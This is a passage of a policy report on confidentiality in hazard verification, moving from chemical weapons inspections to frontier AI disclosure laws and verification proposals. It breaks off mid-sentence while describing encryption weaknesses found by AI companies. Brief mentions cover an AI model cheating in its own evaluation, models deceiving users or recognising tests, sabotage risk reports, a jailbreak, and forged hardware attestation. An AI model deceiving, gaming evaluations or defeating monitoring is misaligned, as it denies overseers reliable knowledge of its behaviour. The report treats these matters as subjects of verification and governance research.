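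Detection also comes late. Radiation had already reached Sweden when the alarm sounded at Forsmark, and the staff then lost time searching their own plant. Iodine tablets work best when taken shortly before or very soon after exposure, so a warning on 26 April would have helped the countries downwind more than any measurement two days later.

The best evidence is often on the territory of the State that wants to hide it. Russia could refuse the European regulators access to Mayak, and its CTBTO stations could stop transmitting. In 1957 a waste tank exploded at Mayak and released about 2,700 terabecquerels of ruthenium-106, more than ten times the estimated release in 2017, along with other substances. The wind kept most of the fallout within the Soviet Union, which did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. Monitoring is far better now, but a State with a large territory and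 a favourable wind can still conceal much about a release.

The main limitation of sensors is that they detect a release only once it has happened, whereas the duty to notify a neighbour is supposed to apply before anything escapes. Tests in 1983 had shown Soviet engineers that inserting the control rods in a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power, a flaw that contributed to the explosion three years later. Air filters in Sweden could not have detected that flaw. Remote sensors also could not detect a faulty seal in a laboratory that stores a dangerous virus. A satellite can detect the heat from a data centre, but not what a frontier AI model running there can do. Channels for reporting AI incidents would still depend on a government's willingness to use them. A neighbour that does not trust the State of origin therefore needs some way to check such hazards at their source.

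## Inspections that protect secrets, from chemical weapons to AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 parties, lets international inspectors into chemical plants and, in principle, into military bases. A State must show that it has complied even if the evidence is secret, but the Convention regulates who may see the evidence, how inspectors must handle it, and what the State must offer if it refuses access. The Convention bans chemical weapons and does not deal with accidents, so a neighbouring State could not use it to learn how far a gas leak might travel. But governments have used its methods for almost thirty years to check dangerous sites while protecting their secrets.

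### What companies must declare

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 covers those with modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks that can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies must also declare plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of other organic chemicals, because somebody could convert the equipment to make weapons.

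Companies report to a national authority, and the State sends annual declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The British authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The Act obliges these organisations to answer the authority's questions and admit inspectors. These duties fill a gap in the 2001 prevention articles, which require a State to share only "available" information. A State may have none because it never asked its companies.

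In 2025 inspectors made 200 visits to industry in 39 countries, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 130 were to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, 49 to sites handling Schedule 2 chemicals, 11 to Schedule 1 sites and 10 to Schedule 3 sites. The usual target is 241 a year. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) explains that the number fell during the COVID-19 pandemic and should return to the target in 2027. That now looks optimistic, since in November 2026 the organisation was missing a quarter of its annual budget of 83 million euros, largely because the United States had not paid its share (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*).

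### How the OPCW keeps what it learns

The OPCW's rules on secrecy are in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, usually called the Confidentiality Annex, which is as binding on States as the Convention's main articles. A State may label any information it supplies as confidential. The label determines how the OPCW must store and handle the information, but does not excuse the State from supplying it. The OPCW (2017) adds in its detailed policy that a State may not use confidentiality to conceal a violation.

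The policy has three levels:

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to a State, a company or the Convention | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished facts about production processes, inspection reports |
| Highly protected | Serious damage | Samples, process diagrams, site photographs, lists of customers and the quantities sold to them |

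A State's declarations can fall into any of the three, depending on how sensitive the State considers them. Other parties still receive the declarations, because they need them to judge whether everyone is complying.

The last row includes the kind of market information that the United Kingdom refused to give Ireland about the MOX plant. OPCW inspectors may need to read such papers during a visit, but the papers can stay locked up at the inspected plant. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, but the annex's ban on disclosure has no time limit. A State gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about its territory.

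If somebody leaks confidential information, the Director-General must investigate and can discipline that person or, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. A separate commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a State and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a company whose formula is leaked by them cannot claim compensation from it.

In the best-known breach, investigators appointed by the OPCW found in February 2020 that two former staff members had broken confidentiality over its inquiry into a war crime, the 2018 chemical attack at Douma, in Syria. Their supporters regarded them as whistleblowers who had questioned the official findings. The case shows that secrecy rules written to protect a host can also restrain an inspector who disagrees with a report. There appears to be no public record of an inspector passing a company's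 formula to a competitor. That is encouraging, though a company might never discover such a leak, or might prefer not to make it public.

### Managed access in a challenge inspection

Inspectors make routine visits only to declared sites. A State that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection of any facility in another member State, declared or not, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains. The suspected State cannot refuse the inspection, though the OPCW's Executive Council can stop a frivolous request by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours.

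*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the Convention's verification annex reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets the timetable. The host State learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. No inspector may be a citizen of the host or the requesting State. The host may negotiate the perimeter, but it must let the inspectors inside within 108 hours of their arrival. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must begin recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors take over when they reach the perimeter. They may also sample air and soil in a 50-metre strip outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site, so a laptop could be taken out unnoticed, though a reactor vessel probably could not.

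Once inside, the team negotiates what it may see. The Convention calls this managed access. The host may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by, among other things:

- removing sensitive papers and shrouding equipment
- logging off computers
- limiting sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- letting inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them
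- in exceptional cases, admitting only individual inspectors to part of the site

An ordinary chemical analysis of a sample would show most of what a factory makes, but the OPCW can set its instruments to report only matches with a library of relevant compounds. An inspector can then learn that a sample contains no sarin without learning anything about a new pesticide in it.

Random selection gives limited protection against cheating. If a site has 40 buildings and one hides something, inspectors who may enter ten at random have a one-in-four chance of choosing it. Random selection works better as a deterrent, because the host does not know in advance which buildings to clean, and better still if the forbidden activity needs several buildings.

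A host that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. It might lift one corner of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. At its rocket propellant factory, State A could cover the rocket motors and keep the tonnage secret while showing that it makes no nerve agent in the hall. The rule resembles the remaining duty in article 14, except that here inspectors are on site and can report how much the host cooperated. A's neighbour would still not learn how far an explosion might reach, because the inspectors did not come to settle that concern.

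The right to protect national security remains a weak point. The Convention says that a host may not use it to hide a violation, but an inspector who is refused access to a room cannot tell why. The 1998 law that implements the Convention in the United States allows the President to deny an inspection that may threaten national security, which the Convention does not permit and other States could easily copy. The Senate had already insisted that samples taken in the United States be analyzed there.

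No challenge inspection has ever taken place. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) described the procedure as "uncharted territory". Governments have rehearsed it, and British trials at military sites in the late 1980s helped to develop managed access. Managed access has a good record in exercises but has never been used in a real confrontation. A State that requests an inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, may provoke a request in return, and may end up clearing a guilty State if the inspectors find nothing. When Benin, Chad and Mauritania raised allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan in 2025, they used the milder right to ask for clarification.

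### Why industry accepted one treaty and resisted another

Chemical companies helped to write these rules. They met governments at a conference in Canberra in 1989, advised negotiators on confidentiality and opened plants for trial inspections. American companies had feared industrial espionage, and lawyers doubted whether international inspectors could enter private property without a warrant. The main American trade association still backed the Convention. The industry wanted to distance itself from poison gas and protect its exports. The Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with States that have not joined, and the association estimated that American companies could lose up to 600 million dollars a year in exports if the Senate rejected it.

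The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. In 1995 its parties began to negotiate a protocol that would add them, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a text of some 200 pages. States would have had to declare certain laboratories, including some that worked on defence against biological weapons, and accept visits to them. They could also have asked for investigations of suspected violations. The draft borrowed managed access and had its own annex on confidentiality.

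On 25 July 2001 the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the other negotiators that the United States could not support the chairman's text, even with changes. He said it would put national security and confidential business information at risk and do little to catch cheats. The negotiations collapsed. Several other governments also had objections, but most American allies had been ready to accept the text.

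The commercial objection was stronger than it had been for chemicals. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and a competitor could grow a culture from the few cells on an inspector's swab. The defence objection also had a concrete basis. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret American projects that included building a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembling a small germ factory from parts bought on the open market. The government called this work defensive but would have found it awkward to declare.

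Inspectors will catch fewer violations if hosts can hide more, so the protocol's drafters could not have answered both the complaint about cheats and the complaint about exposed secrets by changing how much inspectors may see. Companies also had little to gain from the protocol, since the draft offered them nothing like the trade advantages of the chemical treaty.

### Proposals for checking AI without disclosure

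Anyone who copies a model's weights has the product itself, as with a microbe strain. Proposals for AI agreements therefore aim to let a foreign government check a claim about a model without receiving the model. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in Willison, 2026). The request implies that the signatories did not think the existing tools were good enough.

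The simplest approach is to send evaluators into the company and let them report only their conclusions. They could test the model on the company's computers, read internal documents, and tell a neighbouring government whether the model could help somebody make a pathogen, without explaining how it was trained. Their report can show what the model did in the tests, but not that the company has no stronger model elsewhere, and it is reliable only if the evaluators received the real model and truthful answers. The neighbour must also trust people it did not choose, much as an affected State would have to trust a judge who read a classified file in private.

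AI companies already allow a voluntary version of such inspections. In August 2025 METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI gave METR some of the model's normally hidden reasoning and answered questions about its training. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. An OPCW inspector does not need a factory's permission to report a violation, and an evaluator who reports to a foreign government would need similar independence.

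### Records signed by the hardware

A second group of proposals relies on the computers that train the models. Some processors use a built-in secret key to sign a statement about the software they are running, a process called attestation. Companies already sell attestation as part of confidential computing, which shields data even from the machine's owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers confidential computing potentially very useful for checking compliance. Signed records from every processor in a data centre could show how much computing a training run used, and so whether it exceeded an agreed limit, without revealing the data or weights.

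*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes attaching secure devices to AI chips to certify that a run met certain requirements, such as a minimum score on a safety test, without disclosing the model's size or exact test results. If the devices routinely kept records, they could also help to check what happened in a particular incident, such as a model's attempt to cheat in its own evaluation. This would help a neighbouring State decide whether to believe a vague warning it had received.

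Attestation depends on hardware that resists tampering. A State can take as long as it likes to dismantle a processor in its own data centre, which is a much harsher test than most commercial products have to pass. In October 2025, academic researchers used less than 1,000 dollars' worth of equipment to extract attestation keys from servers with recent Intel processors, which allowed them to forge the signed statements. China would also have reason to distrust a key installed by an American company. Signed statements cover only the chips that produce them, so inspectors would need another way to find an undeclared data centre. Companies already sell attestation, but nobody has built a version that rival governments both accept.

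Inspectors could also check a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and a series of saved copies of the weights. They would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training run and check whether each produced the next saved copy. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 60 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. Choi and colleagues proposed such a method in 2023 and tested it experimentally, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. But repeating the training requires the data and the weights, so to keep these secret, inspectors would have to work on a sealed set of computers that both sides trust.

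### Proofs that reveal only the answer

Cryptography could in theory remove the need for anyone to see the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters computed from the training data and weights that doesn't reveal them. If the developer later changed either, the string would no longer match. The developer then computes a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without disclosing anything else. The statement might be that the committed weights came from running an agreed training program on the committed data. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer.

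The mathematics proves only that statement. It does not show that the developer trained no other model, and it can show that the model is safe only if the parties can turn safety into a test that a program can run. They must also agree on that test in advance, whereas a human inspector can notice something unexpected and ask about it.

The immediate obstacle is the extra computing needed for the usual kind of proof, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes as enormous in early 2025. The paper also notes that such proofs do not hide the model's architecture, which may be an industrial secret. Kaizen, a system published in 2024, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps in sequence would take nearly three years, and a model with a trillion parameters is 100,000 times larger.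 The method works on small models but is still only a proposal for frontier ones.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that low-tech methods will probably be critical if governments need verification soon. Many methods require a good deal of access to data centres, so the paper recommends building AI data centres apart from other computing and from sensitive military sites. This is sensible and costs little if planned before construction begins. A State that trains models inside a military complex creates a genuine security reason to keep inspectors out.

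### Whether the visit itself leaks secrets

An inspector learns things just by being inside a plant. The OPCW recognises in its policy that even clothes and belongings can carry information out. Governments also have reason to suspect inspectors' motives. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

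Even if inspectors disclose nothing, hackers may steal secrets from their files. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment next to the OPCW's headquarters. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that it had blocked more than 17,000 suspicious emails in about five months, along with an advanced campaign to break into its systems.

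The usual way to protect secrets during an inspection is to collect less information. A diagram that stays in the factory cannot be stolen from the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague, and an instrument that reports only listed chemicals reveals little else. This works well when inspectors need to learn much less than the company wants to keep secret. With AI, the information they need is often closer to the secret itself. A developer can protect its model's weights by letting evaluators run tests without copying the model. But an evaluator who reads the training code may learn a valuable technique simple enough to remember, and a confidentiality agreement may be the only protection against its reuse. The evaluator may also learn exactly how the model helps to make a weapon, which no responsible government would want in a widely circulated report.

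Hardware records and cryptographic proofs avoid the problem of human memory, but a monitoring device inside a data centre could itself be used for spying. Its makers could publish the design and let each side dismantle a random selection of devices. This would reassure intelligence services less than engineers, because the services would worry about the unopened devices.

Chemical inspectors can also limit a test to listed substances because governments spent years agreeing on the lists. No treaty yet contains a comparable list of forbidden training runs or dangerous capabilities, and cryptography cannot supply one. Until governments agree on such a list, an AI inspector would have to ask broader questions, and a host could more easily object that the answers expose its secrets.

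## Trade secret and security redactions in frontier AI laws

No treaty requires a State to tell others about frontier AI models, but laws in California, New York and the European Union require the companies that develop them to disclose a good deal about their dangers. Each law lets some information stay secret, so these laws are the closest existing example of how secrecy exceptions work for AI. The comparison is imperfect because the companies report to their own regulators, while a State would be informing foreign governments that may be military rivals.

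| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who receives information | What the developer may withhold | Who can see the full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The public and the state's Office of Emergency Services | From published documents, whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws | No official has an express right |
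| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The public and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | The redaction clause gives no official a right |
| EU AI Act | Duties on models since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 | The EU's AI Office, companies that build on the model, and the public | Very little from the AI Office, more from the others | The AI Office |
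| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | Federal agencies | Everything, because taking part is voluntary | Agencies to which the developer gives access |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

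Developers give other information to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence. Large developers send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

SB 53 allows a developer to redact published documents where "necessary" to protect one of the interests listed in the law. The developer must describe the character and justification of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore learn that something is missing, which article 14 of the prevention articles does not expressly guarantee. But the law does not require the developer to offer a substitute, such as a range in place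 of an exact figure.

SB 53 also gives no one a right to read the unredacted text that the developer must keep. The Attorney General, who alone can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, would presumably have to use general investigative powers to obtain it. A court could then overrule a redaction, because the test is whether secrecy is necessary, not whether the developer thinks it is. But someone would first have to suspect that the redaction was improper, most likely an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law, provided they have reasonable cause to believe it.

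The redaction clause does not cover the confidential reports, much as the International Law Commission apparently chose to leave emergency notification outside article 14. But an incident report needs to contain little more than the date, the reason the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The Office may share incident reports with the federal government, the Governor, the Legislature or state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. The list does not include foreign governments, and the reports are exempt from the public records law.

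SB 53 also does not require developers to publish a model's size, its training data or the computing used to train it, so they can keep all three secret without redacting anything. The amount of computing determines whether the law applies. The California Legislature evidently saw that outsiders might be unable to check this, since it told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending changes to the definitions, whether outsiders could verify them. Military use is also largely outside the law, because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity.

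### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought the duties in the original act were broad and not specific enough. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

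The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's redaction clause almost word for word, but several other provisions are stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, their frameworks must describe their methods "in detail", and a repeated violation can cost three million dollars. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their main owners before operating a frontier model in New York.

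The amendment nevertheless removed a check on redactions. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, noted that the earlier version let New York's attorney general and its homeland security division request the unredacted framework. The new clause only requires the developer to keep it. The Department of Financial Services might restore access by regulation, since Davis Wright Tremaine describes its rulemaking power as broad. Until it does, New York's law matches the weakest part of California's.

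Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that, like the other two, centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU relies much less on publication. Under article 53 of its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, on request. The documentation includes most of what SB 53 leaves out: the model's architecture and number of parameters, where its training data came from and how the developer selected it, and the computing power and energy used in training. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must add the results of their safety evaluations. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

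A developer cannot withhold this documentation from the AI Office on the ground that it contains trade secrets. Article 78 requires the officials who receive it to protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as national security interests. They may request only what is strictly necessary, must store it securely, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Chemical weapons inspectors work on the same principle. Article 78 also allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it.

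Developers can disclose less to other recipients. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The public receives a summary of the training data, for which the Commission issued a template in July 2025. Developers have to name large public datasets and the most heavily used websites, but can describe privately licensed data in general terms. They have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025.

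The Act addresses national security mainly by limiting its own scope. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. The exclusion covers systems, not general-purpose models, so a developer could not avoid the documentation duties for a commercial model merely because an army also used it. Those duties depend on the developer placing the model on the market, so they probably would not apply to a model built for a defence ministry and never put on the market.

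The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, adds a model report that sets out the developer's assessment of severe risks and its safeguards. Companies that sign the Code's safety and security chapter normally give this report to the AI Office by the time they release the model. They must not redact it unless national security laws that bind them require it. If the US government classified a finding about an American model, the company could therefore leave it out of the report it sent to Brussels and still comply with the Code. Companies publish only a summary, without sensitive commercial information, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Meta declined to sign the Code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

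Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. An EU official who doubts a claim of secrecy can therefore read the disputed material, though the public has to trust that the official will do so. In California, nobody has an express right to read such material.

### Federal testing in secret

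American developers may soon have fewer state rules to follow. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that sought to counter state regulation of AI. The Justice Department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury (2026). In Congress, a House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

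The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump issued on 2 June, sets up voluntary and confidential testing. It tells agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under terms that protect the developers' intellectual property and forbid disclosure. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing or prior approval.

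The order imposes no duties on developers, so one that dislikes these terms can decline to take part and needs no secrecy exception. If it does take part, the government's measurements of its model's ability to break into computer systems may be classified, and that ability is the kind of fact another State would most want to know. The developer could then probably redact the same finding from its public documents in California, to protect national security or to comply with federal law.

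The government has kept the testing framework secret too. It finished the framework by the August deadline but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It had still not published it by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord, also voluntary, on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

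The US government has been more willing to use compulsion to keep foreigners from accessing a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security concerns about a reported jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) reports that Anthropic had to take both models offline for more than two weeks. Foreign researchers who relied on ordinary access would have been unable to study the jailbreak when they had the most reason to.

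### How much a trade secret can cover

Two weeks before California's governor signed SB 53, Julius Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, published a criticism of bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. All four let developers redact trade secrets from their published safety frameworks, which he thought would allow them to hide information that the public needed.

A trade secret can be almost any confidential information that is valuable because competitors lack it. Model weights and training methods clearly qualify, and system prompts and abandoned lines of research can too. In Hattingh's view, even the fact that a model has a particular capability can be a trade secret if competitors would profit from knowing that the capability is possible.

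Safety tests can also qualify as trade secrets. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a very efficient test that any competitor could copy once it knew the basic idea. The developer might redact the whole procedure and still comply with the law, although nobody outside the company could judge whether the test was any good. Better policing of false claims would not help, because the developer's trade secret claim would be true.

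He also worried that developers would make doubtful claims of secrecy. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when somebody sues, and until then a company has a strong incentive to assume that it is. A developer with an arguable case for secrecy might redact an embarrassing test result, and the redaction would stand unless somebody challenged it. The Illinois and Michigan bills required an annual outside audit, but the developer would choose the auditor, who would have many other things to check and perhaps little interest in disputing trade secret claims.

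Hattingh proposed two changes. The first, a public interest limit, would prevent a developer from relying on trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it for another reason, such as public safety, and a legislature could expressly exempt model weights. This limit is narrower than the override rules in some environmental treaties, because it depends on a judgement about what is necessary instead of a fixed category such as emissions.

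The second was a procedure for challenging redactions. Developers would send each claim and its justification to the attorney general, who would assess the claim and hear from the company before contesting it. The company could suggest another way to disclose the information, and would then publish a revised version. The procedure has precedents in American rules on hazardous chemicals and several state rules on fracking, which already make companies defend their secrets against possible challenge.

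Neither change appears in SB 53 or in the redaction clause of the amended RAISE Act. The procedure seems more useful than the public interest limit for protecting against misuse of security redactions, since the limit would not apply to them. It would also cost little if the attorney general checked only a sample. But the attorney general's office would need staff who can tell a valuable AI technique from an ordinary one, and developers pay such people far more than state governments do.

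### When a promise of secrecy becomes property

Legislatures may find it expensive to add a public interest limit later. The US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without compensation, and American courts treat trade secrets as property. Hattingh argues that a challenge to a disclosure law would probably depend on whether the company had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. Laws that protect every AI trade secret today could help create that expectation.

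The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and a later law allowed the agency to disclose some of the data. The Court held that disclosure could be a taking of property if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had submitted them after the law changed, because by then it knew the agency might disclose them.

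The Court left the law in force and said that Monsanto could claim compensation from the government, although Hattingh describes it as having struck down part of the law. This makes the precedent less of an obstacle, since a legislature can still require disclosure if it is willing to pay for it. Compensation could still be enormous for a secret that cost billions of dollars to develop, and a state government might well be unwilling to take that risk.

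Lower courts have sometimes gone further. In 2002 a federal appeals court invalidated a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of tobacco products if doing so could reduce health risks. Nobody had promised Philip Morris secrecy, but the court inferred a reasonable expectation of it from how American law had traditionally treated tobacco companies. American law has no such tradition for AI yet, so Hattingh wanted legislatures to settle the point at the outset.

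xAI has already tried the argument. An earlier California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data and has no exception for trade secrets. In December 2025 xAI sued to block it, partly on the ground that it took the company's property. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally. That leaves open what would happen to a company that identified a real secret and showed that publication would destroy it.

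All these cases concerned public disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator or another government is much less likely to count as a taking, because it can leave the secret's value intact.

### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. If competitors could read how a company trained its model, they could avoid the cost of the company's failed experiments. Some safety information is also dangerous to publish. An account of exactly which questions a model refuses, and how its filters detect them, would help somebody trying to use the model to build a weapon.

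A company can also copy a rival's model without its weights or code through distillation, which means putting a large number of questions to the model and training its own model on the replies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the technique works well when it taught smaller models to reason using about 800,000 examples, mostly generated with its R1 model. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere markedly improved a model's mathematics by training it on only 1,000 examples containing reasoning by a Google model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

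The reasoning that a model writes before it answers is particularly valuable for this purpose. OpenAI has hidden most of it from users since 2024 and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Outside researchers therefore lose evidence that could show a model is trying to deceive its users or has recognised that it is being tested.

The risk of distillation justifies less secrecy than developers sometimes suggest. A competitor needs many thousands of answers to copy a model, and a published risk assessment contains almost none. The risk is a good reason to limit who may question a model at length and see its full reasoning, but it hardly justifies concealing how a company tests for dangerous capabilities, or that a model failed a test. It is a stronger reason to refuse a foreign government that wants to run its own tests, since thorough testing may produce enough answers to train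 on. A contract could forbid that use, but a company would struggle to enforce it against a government.

### What developers have published

Before these laws, developers left out what they did not want to disclose. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for giving no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or computing. Most system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, still omit these facts without marking a redaction. Some companies have also published the whole report late. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 in July but did not publish a model card until August. SB 53 now requires developers to publish the report no later than the release of any model above the threshold.

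In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's own work, with a limited amount of sensitive text visibly redacted. It let METR, the non-profit that had also evaluated GPT-5, read the report without those redactions and publish a separate review. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its safety policy to provide for regular risk reports. In some circumstances, outside reviewers must examine these reports with "unredacted or minimally-redacted access" and comment publicly on the reasoning.

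This answers much of Hattingh's concern about unchallenged redactions, since outside reviewers read the redacted passages and can object in public. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers and can change the policy. The arrangement also goes further than any American law requires, so a company unwilling to adopt it would not have to.

A few governments have also seen material that the public has not. OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute test its safeguards using versions of its models without the usual restrictions, and gave it access to some of the internal reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute found weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. Britain got this access by agreement with the company, not under any US duty to inform it, and OpenAI would presumably have given no access to a government it did not trust.

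Outsiders can use even a redacted framework to challenge a developer's conduct. In February 2026 the Midas Project, an American watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. The group could make the accusation because OpenAI had published both the commitment and its assessment of the model, but the group could not check for itself how autonomous the model was.

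The December 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclosed about their models and how they built them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, but the questions had changed, so the fall may partly reflect a harder test. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and xAI 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects the companies disclosed least about.

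IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose most of this information and stay in business, although IBM does not compete to build the most capable models and its methods are probably less worth copying. Of the regulators covered here, only the EU's AI Office has a clear legal right to demand the figures on data and compute from the companies that do compete to build them, and article 78 would prevent it from publishing any figures that were trade secrets.

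## Warnings between governments about AI dangers

Once a company tells its own government about a danger, that government largely decides which other governments hear of it. In late 2026 the United States had to make this decision about weaknesses that two AI companies had found in encryption used worldwide.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Such cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, a common method, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but an ordinary computer would take impossibly long to recover them from the result. A mathematical shortcut for reversing the calculation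 weakens every system that uses the method, in every country. Patching those systems cannot remove the weakness, so users have to replace the method.

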